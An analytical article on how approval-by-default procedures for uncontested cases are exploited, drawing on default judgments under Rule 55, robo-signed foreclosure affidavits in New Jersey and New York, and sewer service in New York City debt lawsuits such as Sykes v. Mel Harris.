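# How fast lanes for uncontested cases are exploited, and what that means for AI triage

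## What a fast lane for uncontested cases is, and what it takes for granted

A fast lane for uncontested cases is a route by which an institution approves a request, with little or no examination of its merits, because nobody has objected to it. American courts handle unpaid debts and mortgage foreclosures this way, and often wills. Courts in Germany and across the European Union issue payment orders on the same principle, and YouTube uses it to decide who collects the royalties on a song. If somebody does object, the case goes to a person who weighs both sides. The arrangement saves a great deal of work, but it also gives dishonest people a reason to make a case look undisputed.

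Fast lanes in very different institutions have the same few parts. The *filer* submits the case and gains from its approval. The *absent party* is the person whose rights are at stake and whose objection would take the case out of the lane, such as the alleged debtor in a debt lawsuit. The *notice* is the message informing the absent party of the case and how to object. The *decider* is the official or software that approves the case. By rule, the filer wins if no objection arrives by the deadline.

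Rule 55 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in the United States federal courts, is about the plainest written version of a fast lane. Lee and Cantone (2024) describe its two steps in *Default and Default Judgment Practices in the District Courts*, written for the committee that looks after the civil rules. First, when a defendant has not responded, the filer shows this to the clerk of the court, usually by *affidavit* (a sworn written statement that a court may accept in place of a witness), and the clerk must record a default. Second, if the claim is for a fixed sum, the filer submits another affidavit giving the amount due, and the clerk must enter a *default judgment*, which is a judgment for the filer because the other side did not respond. The text of the rule does not require a judge to see such a case.

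Clerks do check requests. The federal court for central California has a form listing a clerk's reasons for rejecting one: there is no proof that the defendant received the papers, the names do not match exactly, the time to respond has not run out, or the amount requested is higher than the amount in the complaint. At another large court, staff told Lee and Cantone that they compare the sum in the affidavit with the sum in the complaint and do not look beyond those two documents. Both documents come from the filer, so a wrong amount will pass this check if it is the same in both.

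Many federal courts are more cautious than the rule. Of the 88 districts that answered Lee and Cantone, 36 let the clerk enter these judgments, 34 send every one to a judge, and in the other 18 the clerk could act but rarely does. The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would match the rule to this practice by changing the clerk's "must" to "may". Comments are open until February 2027, and the change would probably take effect in December 2028. The committee worries mainly about cases where delivery is doubtful or where interest and lawyers' fees are hard to compute. It sees little else at stake in federal court, where, unlike in state courts, defaults now end fewer than 2% of civil cases.

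### Why institutions build them

The drafters of Rule 55 gave their reasons at a meeting in November 1935, and Lee and Cantone reprint the transcript. William Mitchell, the chairman and a former attorney general, argued that letting the clerk act on an affidavit "saves five or ten minutes of the judge's time". George Wickersham, another former attorney general, added that the judge exercises no more judgment in such cases than the clerk does, and that the defendant can always ask the court to reopen the matter. Their argument assumes that a judge adds nothing when nobody disagrees and that any mistake can be repaired. But repair depends on the defendant finding out about the lawsuit. IAALS's *Preventing Whack-a-Mole Management of Consumer Debt Cases* (2020) points out that when notice never arrived, the first sign of the lawsuit may be an attempt to seize wages, and by then the court may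 have archived the file that would show what went wrong.

The drafters' remarks rest on a sensible idea about information. Most claims are valid, and the person a claim is made against usually knows better than any official whether it is. The court gets an objection without doing any work, and the objection shows it where to spend its effort. The Conference of Chief Justices' *Call to Action* (2016), a reform program from the heads of the state supreme courts, applies the same thinking. It urges courts to triage civil cases as soon as they arrive and give each one the attention it needs and no more.

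Judges have another reason to leave objections to the parties. IAALS, a legal-reform institute at the University of Denver, says that a court that raised defenses for an absent defendant would traditionally look partisan, and in some places might breach its ethical duties. One such defense is that a debt is too old to sue on. Every state sets a time limit, but in most states the defendant has to bring it up. If nobody does, the court gives judgment on the expired debt.

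The chief justices also want uncontested judgments to meet the same standards of due process and proof as contested ones. It is hard to see how a court can do that and still save the five or ten minutes. According to IAALS, few courts have time to review the documents behind a request for default judgment.

### How much traffic the lane carries

Consumer debt is the largest example. A 2020 Pew Charitable Trusts review found that, over the previous decade, courts had ended more than 70% of debt lawsuits with a default judgment in the places where data exist. In 2018, only two states published default figures for any of their debt cases. Other estimates vary widely. IAALS cites a 2015 study of state courts that found default judgments in at least a quarter of consumer debt cases, with another 22% ending in judgments of an unspecified kind, while the Federal Trade Commission gave a range of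 60% to 95%. Pew's *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) gives a top figure of 82%. "Over 70%" is a fair working estimate for the country, but there is no national count.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) estimates that businesses filed up to 4.7 million debt suits in 2022. If 70% of those ended in default, courts entered about 3.3 million default judgments on one year's filings. At Mitchell's five to ten minutes each, those judgments would take 275,000 to 550,000 hours, or very roughly the full-time work of 140 to 275 judges for a year. That time covers signing the order, not checking whether the money is owed.

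### What silence proves

A fast lane treats a defendant's silence as a sign that the claim is valid, and it often is. Many defendants owe the money, cannot pay it and see no point in going to court. But IAALS lists other common reasons for not responding. The complaint may say too little for the defendant to judge whether the debt is real, the defendant may not know how to contest it or negotiate, or the notice may never have arrived. Pew adds that some people cannot miss work or find child care, and others do not recognize the company suing them because it is a debt buyer that bought the account from their bank.

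An illustrative calculation shows how much these reasons matter. Suppose that 5% of claims are bad, meaning that the defendant owes nothing, owes a different sum, or owes it to somebody else. Defendants contest 10% of the valid claims and, when notice reaches them, 60% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 855 valid ones and 20 bad ones then go unanswered, so about 2.3% of the uncontested claims are bad, less than half the share among all claims. When the fast lane works this way, as its designers hoped, the judge looks at only 125 cases and finds 30 of the 50 bad claims among them.

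If the people who file bad claims keep the notice from arriving, nobody answers any of the 50 bad claims, and they make up 5.5% of the pool, a larger share than in the intake. If the easy win also attracts more of these filers, so that bad claims make up 15% of the intake, they make up 16.4% of the pool.

| Per 1,000 claims | Bad claims filed | Cases contested | Bad claims among those | Approved unexamined | Bad claims among those |
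|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice arrives | 50 | 125 | 30 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| Filers of bad claims suppress notice | 50 | 95 | 0 | 905 | 50 (5.5%) |
| Same, and bad claims triple | 150 | 85 | 0 | 915 | 150 (16.4%) |

In the last two rows, all the judge's effort goes to valid claims. The number of disputes falls from 125 to 95 to 85 as things get worse, so an administrator who watched only that number would conclude that the lane was improving.

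Let *v* be the share of valid claims that defendants contest and *b* the share of bad ones. The odds that an unanswered claim is bad are the odds at intake multiplied by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *v*). With working notice the multiplier is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If filers suppress notice of every bad claim, it is 1/0.9, or 1.11. An unanswered claim is less likely to be bad than one picked at random only if defendants contest bad claims more often than valid ones. In this example the two rates are equal when filers suppress notice for five out of every six bad claims, and past that point an unanswered claim is more likely to be bad than one picked at random.

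The 60% may well be too high. According to Pew, fewer than 10% of people sued for debt have a lawyer, and a Utah study it cites found that defendants with a lawyer won 53% of the time, compared with 19% for those without. People with strong cases may be more likely to find a lawyer, so the gap may overstate how much lawyers help. If wrongly sued people contest only 15% of bad claims, 4.7% of uncontested claims are bad even when every notice arrives, and a defendant's silence is almost no evidence that the claim is valid.

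### Fraud, carelessness and honest error

A *false entry* is a case that does not belong in the fast lane but gets in through fraud or misclassification. Fraud means that the filer expects an objection and acts to prevent it. A careless filer does not know whether the claim or the address is right and has not checked. An honest error is one made despite reasonable care, as when two people share a name and a former address.

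These have different effects on the pool. If half of all notices were lost at random, for valid and bad claims alike, the pool in the example above would be 3.7% bad. If every notice were lost, it would be 5% bad, the same as the intake. Random failure can therefore make silence worthless as evidence that a claim is valid, but silence can be misleading only if notices fail more often for bad claims.

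Carelessness is probably more common in bad claims than in good ones. Debt buyers pay a fraction of a debt's face value, sometimes less than one cent on the dollar, so they have little reason to spend money verifying it. A filer with an old address is also more likely to have an old balance or the wrong name. Much of what looks like fraud in the totals may therefore be carelessness. The clerk cannot tell the two apart, because a false affidavit reads the same whether the filer lied or never checked. Telling them apart takes a check outside the file, such as an audit of randomly chosen cases.

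### Four ways in

The most direct way to get a case wrongly treated as uncontested is to keep the notice from reaching the defendant. In many American jurisdictions the filer must notify the defendant, often by first-class mail to the last known address, and has no duty to make sure the address is right. The filer therefore controls the notice, even though it gains if the defendant doesn't respond. Some process servers, who are hired to deliver court papers, have sworn to deliveries they never made, a practice known as sewer service.

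Some deciders want a positive sign of agreement, which a filer can fake by forging a signature, for example, or by submitting a settlement with an opponent who does not exist. This works wherever the decider knows the absent party only through papers the filer supplies. Such a file may look better than one with no reply, because an opponent appears to have read the claim and accepted it.

A filer can also pick someone who cannot object, without tampering with the notice or the reply. Lawmakers have recognized that silence means nothing from some of these people. Rule 55 forbids the clerk to enter a default judgment against a minor or an incompetent person, and a resolution of the Conference of Chief Justices notes that federal law requires creditors to file an affidavit on whether the defendant is on active military duty. But the court again relies on the filer's own sworn statement that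 the defendant is an adult, competent and a civilian. The rules also leave out others who cannot object, such as the dead and heirs who do not know they have inherited.

The last way is to file more cases than anyone can check. This needs no deception, and the lane exists to serve large filers with sound claims, but the volumes are now very large. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, brought 23% of all debt suits in 2025 in the four states with data, and that its filings had risen nearly fivefold since 2019. In Connecticut, the ten largest filers brought 80% of debt cases in 2024, up from 64% in 2019.

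Contract filings rose 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other civil cases did not keep pace. The National Center for State Courts, a research body for the state courts, suspects that artificial intelligence contributed by making complaints cheaper to draft. The timing fits poorly, though, because ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022, and a rebound from the pandemic lull would explain much of that year's increase.

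Whatever the cause, more filings leave courts less time for each, and courts can then stop enforcing even a formal requirement of proof. IAALS describes a 2013 study of 90 debt-buyer lawsuits from across New York State. Court rules required proof of the claim with every request for default judgment. None of the 90 files met that requirement, but the courts granted 97% of the requests.

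## Foreclosures in New Jersey and New York: mass-signed affidavits

In foreclosure cases, unlike the debt-buyer lawsuits, courts did receive the required proof, sworn and notarized, but the people who swore to it often had not checked it. Foreclosure is the legal process a lender uses to sell a borrower's home and recover what it is owed. Some states let lenders do this without going to court, but New Jersey and New York require a court case.

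New Jersey sends uncontested foreclosures to the Office of Foreclosure, a unit of the court administration in Trenton. Its staff review the lender's papers and recommend a judgment. They cannot make rulings, so the judgments go out under the name of one designated judge, traditionally the general equity judge in Mercer County. According to the New Jersey Administrative Office of the Courts' *In the Matter of Residential Mortgage Foreclosure Pleading and Document Irregularities* (2010), the office's review is the only one an uncontested foreclosure gets, and the court rules limit what it covers. A contested case goes to a judge in the county where the lender filed.

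Lenders filed 21,752 foreclosures in New Jersey in court year 2006 and 65,222 in court year 2010. In 2010 defendants filed about 11,500 answers, but the courts treated only about 4,500 cases as contested. Court administrators put that at 6% of filings, though their own figures give nearly 7%. If only half of the remaining 60,700 cases reached judgment, the courts issued about 120 judgments in one judge's name every working day.

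About 7,000 answers therefore left the case classified as uncontested. That is an upper limit on the number of households, because one case can draw several answers, for instance from a second lender with a claim on the house. Up to one in nine of the "uncontested" cases had a defendant who had filed an answer.

In New Jersey, a homeowner can answer a foreclosure complaint and still be treated as not contesting it. *How to File a Motion in a Foreclosure Case* (2018), the New Jersey Administrative Office of the Courts' instructions for litigants, defines a contesting answer as one that challenges the lender's right to foreclose. An answer that does not do so "with specificity" is non-contesting, and the case stays with the Office of Foreclosure. The courts were already sorting answers this way in 2010. An answer saying that the homeowner has lost her job and needs time is non-contesting. An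 answer saying that the bank agreed to change the terms of the loan may also be non-contesting, although federal examiners later found cases in which such an agreement should have stopped the foreclosure.

The office holds no hearings, and a homeowner cannot object to a motion there by appearing in person. The objection must be detailed and made in writing within ten days. Most people would need a lawyer to do that, and court staff may not give legal advice.

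### Signing without reading

When a borrower doesn't contest a foreclosure, the judgment rests on the lender's affidavit. The signer swears that they have personal knowledge of the account, that the borrower has defaulted and that the stated sum is due. *Robo-signing* means signing such affidavits in bulk without knowing or checking what they say. In November 2010 Legal Services of New Jersey, a legal aid organization, sent the state's Supreme Court a report on the practice. On December 20 the court administration responded with Administrative Order 01-2010, which collected what bank employees had admitted under oath, mostly in Florida lawsuits.

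| Company | Sworn testimony | Documents per signer per working day |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Eight people signed about 18,000 affidavits a month | about 107 |
| GMAC | Thirteen people signed about 10,000 documents a month (later revised to 6,000–8,000) | about 37 (22–29) |
| OneWest | One employee signed about 750 documents a week, at 30 seconds or less each | about 150 |
| Bank of America | One employee signed about 400 documents a day | about 400 |
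| Wells Fargo | One employee signed 300 to 500 documents in about two hours a day | 300–500 |

The Wells Fargo employee had between 14 and 24 seconds for each document. The eight people on the Chase team could not have checked all their affidavits. At half an hour each, 18,000 affidavits a month would take 9,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 55 people.

In a New Jersey bankruptcy case decided in 2006, an employee of a document contractor admitted signing stacks of signature pages with no documents attached. Lawyers for the lender, EverHome, testified that for at least four years they had knowingly attached pre-signed pages to statements that borrowers were in default. They filed at least 251 of these statements in the employee's name after she had left the contractor. In another New Jersey case, an employee of a company tied to a foreclosure law firm admitted notarizing about fifty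 documents a day, often without the signer in the room. The firm then spent $175,000 redoing some 3,000 mortgage transfers, or about $58 each.

The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which insures many mortgages, examined the five largest servicers of those loans. Servicers collect payments and run foreclosures for whoever owns the loan. The inspector general's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) found robo-signed affidavits in all 14 insurance claims it sampled. Some employees signed up to 600 documents a day. Wells Fargo had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation" solely so that they could sign, including one who had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

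In March 2008 the bank cut the time for processing an affidavit from 5–7 days to 1–2 days. Signers received a batch at 9 a.m. and had to return it by noon. To show that her department needed more staff, one manager began a two-week study in which her team read and verified the affidavits before signing them. Within days, senior managers noticed the backlog and told her to go back to signing without reading.

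At Chase, employees who prepared affidavits had a target of 40 a day and seven days to get each one signed. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), one of them told the auditors that she looked for the supervisors who signed quickest, so her affidavits went to those who read least. Chase had also closed its quality control division in 2008. At both Chase and Wells Fargo, managers or lawyers sat in on the auditors' interviews, which probably made employees less forthcoming. Wells Fargo first gave the auditors the names of 14 signers and notaries, and eventually 35.

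This proves that the signers' claim to have checked was false, but it doesn't settle whether the borrowers owed the money. A court that believed it had a witness had only a signed printout from the servicer's computer, and the signature added no information.

### How New Jersey's inquiry ended

Under New Jersey's order, six companies that the testimony had implicated (the five in the table and Citi Residential) had to show Judge Mary Jacobson why the courts should not suspend their uncontested foreclosures. Another 24 lenders and servicers, each with at least 200 foreclosure filings that year, had 45 days to show that their practices were sound. They did so in written certifications to a retired judge, Walter Barisonek, while the Office of Foreclosure kept processing their cases. In every residential foreclosure, the lender's lawyer now also had to certify that a named employee of the lender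 had personally reviewed the documents and confirmed they were accurate.

On February 2, 2012, the New Jersey Administrative Office of the Courts closed the matter. Barisonek had cleared all 24. The other six could resume once a second retired judge, Richard Williams, found that their procedures looked reliable on their face and they agreed to monitoring. The Office of Foreclosure kept only PHH Mortgage and EverBank, the company behind EverHome, under periodic review.

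Barisonek could have asked for more documents or live testimony, but the inquiry began with lenders' sworn descriptions of how they produced sworn statements. Federal examiners, who visited the companies and read files, were more critical. In April 2011 they took enforcement action against 14 servicers. Seven of the banking groups among them were also on New Jersey's list of 24: Aurora, HSBC, MetLife, PNC, Sovereign, SunTrust and U.S. Bank. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because the federal complaints varied by company and went beyond affidavits, and the lenders may have fixed their procedures by 2012. Even so, it is hard to put much weight on a clearance that started from the lenders' own accounts.

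### New York's affirmation and the parked cases

On October 20, 2010, two months before New Jersey's court system acted, New York's chief judge, Jonathan Lippman, began requiring lenders' lawyers to file an affirmation, a lawyer's formal statement to the court. It had to certify that they had taken reasonable steps to verify the papers, including reading them carefully and asking the lender about them. New residential foreclosure cases afterwards fell from an average of 3,500 a month to 775, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *2011 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2011). In Westchester County, north of New York City, they fell from about 200 a month to 30.

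This is close to a natural experiment. The rule took effect on a known date, covered every lender, and did not change how many borrowers were behind on their payments. If lenders had been checking their papers all along, complying would have taken a phone call and a form. The 78% fall suggests that they had not been, or that the papers would not survive a check. The affirmation was only one more signature, but the person signing was now a lawyer, who could lose their license over a false one.

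Some of the fall in filings may have come from lenders' own pauses rather than the new rule. Ally, the parent of GMAC, suspended evictions in September 2010. On September 30, Chase suspended foreclosures in states that handle them through courts, and on October 8 Bank of America froze foreclosure sales. But Bank of America announced on October 18 that it would resume, and Chase expected its delay to last months, while New York's filings stayed low for two years. The rule probably accounts for most of the later part of the slump. Separating the two effects in the first few months would require monthly filings from a similar state with no such rule.

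The slump was also partly an illusion, because many lenders sued and then went no further. A New York lender starts a foreclosure by filing a summons and complaint with the county clerk. No judge sees the case until somebody files a request for judicial intervention, and in new cases the affirmation was due only with that request. The court system's *2012 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2012) put the number of these stalled cases at about 6,000 in Brooklyn and Queens alone. Its best explanation was that the lenders could not comply with the affirmation rule. By the following year the five counties of New York City had found more than 7,500 such cases. Most counties elsewhere could not readily identify theirs.

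At the old rate, courts would have taken in about 38,500 cases in the eleven months from November 2010, but they recorded 7,924. The 7,500 parked cases explain only a modest part of that gap of some 30,000, even allowing for those that nobody counted upstate. It seems that lenders held back many lawsuits altogether and left others half-started.

A parked case was worse for homeowners than a slow one. New York requires a settlement conference, where borrower and lender meet at the courthouse to look for a way to avoid the sale, but the court scheduled it only after the lender filed its request. Until then, the lawsuit stayed open, and a rule meant to protect homeowners kept them from the most useful thing the court had to offer.

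In June 2012 the court system gave its judges power to call in parked cases without waiting for the lender. Brooklyn began with more than 3,000 of them, and legal aid lawyers and housing counselors met the homeowners who came. The effort took a great deal of staff time and produced about 7,000 appearances by the autumn of 2013. It also led lenders to file the missing request in just over 800 cases.

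Meanwhile, the number of new cases was rising again. The New York State Unified Court System's *2013 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2013) projected about 44,000 for the year, more than in 2011 and 2012 combined and not far below the 48,000 of 2009. The court system inferred that banks had become better able to meet the requirement. They may have hired people to read the files, or they may only have become better at producing affirmations. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and none of the three annual reports mentions a test of whether the affirmations were true.

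New York closed the gap with a law that took effect on August 30, 2013. It requires the lender's lawyer to file a certificate of merit with the complaint, so a lender can no longer start a case without vouching for it. New Jersey had asked for its certification at that point from the beginning. In New York, the difference in timing decided whether thousands of people got a hearing, and every fast lane raises the same question of where to put a check.

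### Homeowners who did not come

Homeowners in New York also became more likely to attend settlement conferences. Before laws passed in 2009 and 2010 widened the use of these conferences, the court system estimated that 90% of homeowners failed to appear. Between November 2010 and September 2011, only 10% missed all their conferences. Administrators credited the new laws and a public outreach campaign, not the affirmation.

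The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 90% is an estimate with no stated method and the later figure covers a selected group. After October 2010, new cases reached a conference only if the lender's lawyer was willing to sign the affirmation, and homeowners in parked cases had no conference to miss. The count is also unclear. Of the 7,924 new cases in that period, the court system's figures on legal representation cover 4,980. In the other 2,944, either the homeowner defaulted or no conference had taken place, and the number in each group is unknown.

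The later reports count defaults per conference, not per homeowner. In the year to October 2013 there were 10,346 defaults in 91,522 conferences, or 11%. But according to the 2011 report, a case needs four to eight appearances. If each default was a different homeowner, and the cases that went ahead took that many appearances, then between a third and a half of homeowners defaulted. This rough estimate suggests that the 10% figure either did not last or never measured quite what it seems to.

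Even a rate of 50% would be far below 90%, so some of the change is surely real. Much of the earlier silence must then have come from how the courts approached homeowners, not from a decision to give up the house. The silent homeowners did not necessarily have good defenses. People came to these conferences to negotiate, and a borrower who hopes for a lower monthly payment usually accepts that the debt exists. But they still had things to say that were worth hearing, and almost none of them spoke up under the old arrangement.

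### Did the borrowers owe the money?

The lenders replied that their paperwork had been careless but their foreclosures were right. Ally called its own fault "an important but technical defect". A good deal of evidence supports the lenders.

In late 2010 federal bank regulators visited the 14 servicers and read about 2,800 foreclosure files. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators reported in April 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that the servicers generally held the documents that gave them the right to foreclose. Some affidavits stated a different sum from the servicer's own records. The difference was typically under $500, and in nearly half of these cases it went against the borrower. That is about what carelessness would produce, since a servicer padding its claims would err in its own favor far more often.

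The examiners acknowledged that their results do not give a rate for the industry, because they picked some files based on complaints or local foreclosure volumes and the rest on their own judgment. They did not fully analyze payment histories, so they could have missed cases where a servicer had credited a borrower's payments to the wrong account. The file would show the borrower as delinquent, and the affidavit would match it. They also could not see any conversation in which an employee had told a borrower to fall behind to qualify for easier terms. They did find a small number of foreclosures that should have stopped even though the borrower was behind on payments, because the borrower was on active military duty, had just filed for bankruptcy or had been approved for a trial loan modification.

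HUD's auditors tried to trace the sums in 36 Chase affidavits back to the records. Chase could produce support for only four, because its foreclosure software had overwritten the account histories. Three of those four had the wrong interest and late charges. A Chase lawyer replied that the figures had matched when the bank rechecked a selection for another regulator, but that selection came from the previous six months. Four affidavits are too few to estimate an error rate. The other 32 are more troubling, because by then nobody, including Chase, could tell whether the sums were right. The other HUD samples do not help much here. The 14 Wells Fargo claims were not a statistical sample and concern how people signed, not what borrowers owed. The HUD Office of Inspector General (2012) picked its 28 CitiMortgage claims by hand, 19 of them for their high losses.

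The Independent Foreclosure Review was the most ambitious attempt at an answer. Regulators ordered the servicers to hire outside consultants to look for borrowers harmed by errors among the more than 4.4 million people in foreclosure in 2009 or 2010. A full file could run to 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review* explains that regulators stopped the work at most of the companies after nearly two years because the consultants needed much more time and had not found widespread financial injury. Instead, 15 companies paid $3.9 billion to all the eligible borrowers, whether or not anyone had found harm, an average of under $900 each.

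By then consultants had finished 103,820 files, 14% of those they planned to review. The *Foreclosure-Related Consent Orders Status Report* (2014), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, reports that 8.9% of the finished files contained an error and 4.5% of the borrowers qualified for payment. Many of the harmful errors involved small fees, and very few errors invalidated a foreclosure.

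That 4.5% is a poor guide to the error rate across all the files. Chase supplied 59% of the finished files, mostly checks on borrowers in bankruptcy that turned up nothing, and its error rate was 0.6%. Without Chase the rate is about 10%, and at PNC it was 23.9%. The consultants also seem to have finished the files without errors first. An appendix lists other files on which they had done their initial work but not the final review, with error rates between 65% and 86%. The final review might have overturned many of those preliminary findings, but the 4.5% is probably too low because it leaves them all out.

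The consultants also used different standards. The GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013), by the audit office of the US Congress, found that eight of the 14 review plans assumed an error rate of zero when setting sample sizes, while three assumed 3% and three assumed 10%. One consultant would look further after finding a single error, and another only after finding five. These differences made it hard to combine the results into an error rate for the industry.

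The best evidence comes from OneWest, the bank whose employee spent half a minute or less on each document. OneWest chose to let its review continue, and by February 2014 its consultant had checked whether the borrowers on 178,886 loans were really in default. It found 23 who were not, or about one in 7,800. At that rate, New Jersey's 65,222 filings would include about eight such people. The consultant also tested 3,836 cases for whether OneWest had the right to foreclose and found none in which it did not. It recommended payments averaging about $340 to 10,781 borrowers, nearly all for minor matters such as fees. OneWest had hired the consultant, subject to the regulators' approval, and the work was not quite finished. A review that relied on the bank's own records could also miss a payment that the bank had never recorded. But even if the true error rate were a hundred times higher, it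 would be only about 1.3%.

So the affidavits were mostly true, though the signers did not know it. The fast lane gave the right result when the servicer's records were accurate and arrears were all that mattered. It did much worse when something else mattered too. In the same OneWest review, the consultant tested 892 loans under the federal law that restricts foreclosure and caps interest for people on active military duty, and found errors in 54 of them (6%). Some of those borrowers may well have been behind on their payments, but arrears alone did not decide their cases.

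## Debt lawsuits in New York City: defendants who were never told

Mortgage servicers had files on the debts they swore to, even though they didn't read them. A company suing over an old credit card balance may have bought the debt along with thousands of others and have little more than a row of data about it. The person it sues may not learn of the case until their employer starts withholding part of their pay.

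The worst version of this is sewer service. According to Rock (2025), in *5 Key Takeaways From Our Investigation Into ‘Sewer Service’*, the phrase comes from servers who threw court papers in the sewer instead of delivering them.

### From purchased debt to seized wages

Two sworn statements carry a debt from the buyer's database to the defendant's paycheck, and people working for the filer sign both.

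Debt buyers purchase portfolios of accounts from banks or other sellers. In *Sykes v. Mel Harris and Associates*, an opinion from the federal court in Manhattan, Chin (2012) wrote that one group of buyers received electronic data on the accounts, a bill of sale, some sample credit agreements, and the seller's warranties about the debts. They typically did not receive signed agreements from the borrowers, and in many instances no signed agreements existed.

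A law firm uses the data to write complaints and files them in the New York City Civil Court. It hires an agency whose servers take the papers to the defendants and sign an *affidavit of service* for each delivery. A server may leave the papers with a relative or roommate at the address instead of handing them to the defendant. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the firm sends the court the affidavit of service and an *affidavit of merit*, in which someone swears to know about the debt firsthand. The court then enters a default judgment, which lets the creditor garnish the defendant's wages by collecting part of each paycheck from the employer.

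*Have You Been Sued for Credit Card Debt?* (Rock and Mellins, 2025), an investigation for the news site New York Focus, describes a Harlem resident who went through all of this without knowing it. Capital One sued the man, who appears under the pseudonym Sam Gordon, for $3,620 in 2021. That October, a server swore that he had gone to Gordon's apartment and handed the papers to a relative named Damien. Gordon lives alone and says he knows nobody by that name. He learned about the lawsuit in April 2024 from a notice that his wages were about to be garnished. He found legal help to challenge the judgment, and Capital One eventually abandoned the case.

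Gordon had fallen behind on his bills after a mental health crisis and a bicycle accident, so he may well have owed the money. As with the foreclosures, a false affidavit does not mean there was no debt. But it deprived him of the chance to dispute the amount or negotiate before the bank had a judgment against him.

### Sykes v. Mel Harris

In October 2009, Monique Sykes sued over a judgment of this kind. The case grew to cover the debt buyers, which were subsidiaries of the holding company Leucadia National Corporation, as well as their law firm, Mel S. Harris and Associates, and Samserv, the agency that served the papers. Sykes and three other New Yorkers had each lost a debt lawsuit by default, and each denied receiving the papers.

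The Leucadia companies filed 124,838 cases in the city's civil court between 2006 and 2009, about 125 every working day, and Mel Harris handled 99.63% of them. In the "vast majority" of cases, the defendant did not appear. Between 2007 and 2010 the companies won 49,114 default judgments. Because the two counts cover different years, their ratio only roughly estimates the share of cases that ended in default. The companies did not dispute either number.

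Comparing the times in Samserv's own records was a simple way to test its affidavits of service. On 517 occasions, three servers claimed to have delivered papers in two or more places at the same time. One swore to nine deliveries at nine locations at 4 p.m. on March 29, 2007, and another claimed two at 6:59 p.m. on November 28 of that year. On many other occasions, the claimed times were too close together for the server to have traveled from one address to the next.

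Samserv served papers in 94,123 Mel Harris cases between January 2007 and January 2011. Each double booking means that at least one affidavit gives the wrong time, so if all 517 occurred in those cases, at least one affidavit in about 180 was false in that respect. The real share is probably higher, because the test misses servers who invent visits but space them plausibly, for example twenty minutes apart.

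Benjamin Lamb, the server with the two deliveries at 6:59, told Rock and Mellins that typing errors among tens of thousands of affidavits explained why the records had him in two places at once on at least 66 occasions. This is plausible for some of them, since someone who makes each affidavit by editing the last one and forgets to change the time will produce this kind of duplicate. But it is a poor explanation for another server's record of nine deliveries at once, and it doesn't explain the trips that were too fast to make, because a copied time would be identical to the previous one. Lamb said that the most anyone could hold him guilty of was "not reading the affidavit before I signed it", which is robo-signing of the document that is supposed to prove the defendant knows about the case.

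Chin concluded that the records and the number of default judgments gave "substantial support" to the claim that Samserv regularly engaged in sewer service. He was deciding whether the four New Yorkers could sue on behalf of everybody in the same position, and he left the question of fraud for later. The case then settled, so no court ruled on that question.

### One affidavit in fifty

One man, Mel Harris's director of information technology, signed the affidavits of merit, as many as 350 a week. In each he swore that he had personal knowledge of the debt, and in all but two that he was a custodian of the debt buyer's records. In those two he said he was the custodian of records for the company that had sold the debt. The sellers were Sears and Chase Manhattan Bank, and he apparently worked for neither.

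Software filled in a template with the account number, the original creditor and the balance, and printed the affidavits in batches of up to 50. The director then did what he called a quality check, comparing one affidavit from the batch with the firm's database. If the two matched, he signed the rest without reading them.

Suppose a bank sells an account that the customer has already paid off, but its data still show a balance of $2,000. The buyer loads that balance into its database, the software prints it on the affidavit, and the check finds that the two match. The check would also miss a debt that belongs to another person with the same name. Reading all 50 affidavits would not have helped, because each one was a copy of the record he was checking it against. The check could catch only a broken template or a printing fault. A court clerk who compares the affidavit with the complaint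 has the same problem.

The main weakness was that the director did not compare the affidavits he checked with anything outside the database, such as the bank's statements or the customer's own account of the debt. Checking only one in 50 mattered less. At 350 affidavits a week, that meant about seven checks. If 5% of the debts were wrong, comparing those seven with outside evidence would have exposed a bad one after about three weeks on average.

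The settlement came to $59 million and canceled nearly 200,000 default judgments, or just under $300 for each. The opinion had counted 49,114, but that covered only four years of wins by the Leucadia companies. Three lawyers and the process-serving agency had to leave the industry. Lamb and the other servers could keep working but had to take steps to prevent future sewer service. In 2010, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, tried to cancel more than 100,000 judgments over sewer service, but the effort faded when he could not find enough evidence of fraud. Comparing the servers' logs side by side probably made the difference in Sykes.

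### GPS trackers and invented relatives

New York City tightened its rules for process servers in 2010, while the Sykes case was under way. Servers had to pass a licensing exam, keep electronic logs and carry a GPS tracker, and they must now take time-stamped photographs. The rules make it hard for a server to claim visits to nine addresses at 4 p.m., as in Samserv's records, because the GPS data would contradict the claim.

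The New York Legal Assistance Group, a legal aid organization, sued two process servers, their agency and a law firm in 2020. It alleged that the servers had adapted by going to the right addresses to create the GPS record and then serving nobody. Each had claimed to serve dozens of people at more than 40 apartments in under three hours, or less than four and a half minutes per apartment, including the walk between them. Out of hundreds of attempts, the servers said they had handed the papers to a relative of the defendant 94% of the time. The case settled in 2023 for $1.35 million. The two servers had to leave the industry, and the agency may no longer use servers with a disciplinary record for fraudulent service.

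A server who wants to invent a recipient has good reason to choose a relative of the defendant. The GPS record proves that the server was at the building but not who opened the door, and the court has no list of who lives there. Claiming to have served the defendant in person is riskier, because the defendant could later prove they were somewhere else. One caller to a New York legal hotline had been on an airplane when, according to the affidavit, a server handed him the papers.

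The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with honest work, even without knowing the normal rate. If one defendant in five lived alone, a server could truthfully report finding a relative at most 80% of the time, and only if a relative was home and answered the door in all the remaining cases. The figure comes from the lawyers who sued, and the case settled, so nobody tested it at trial.

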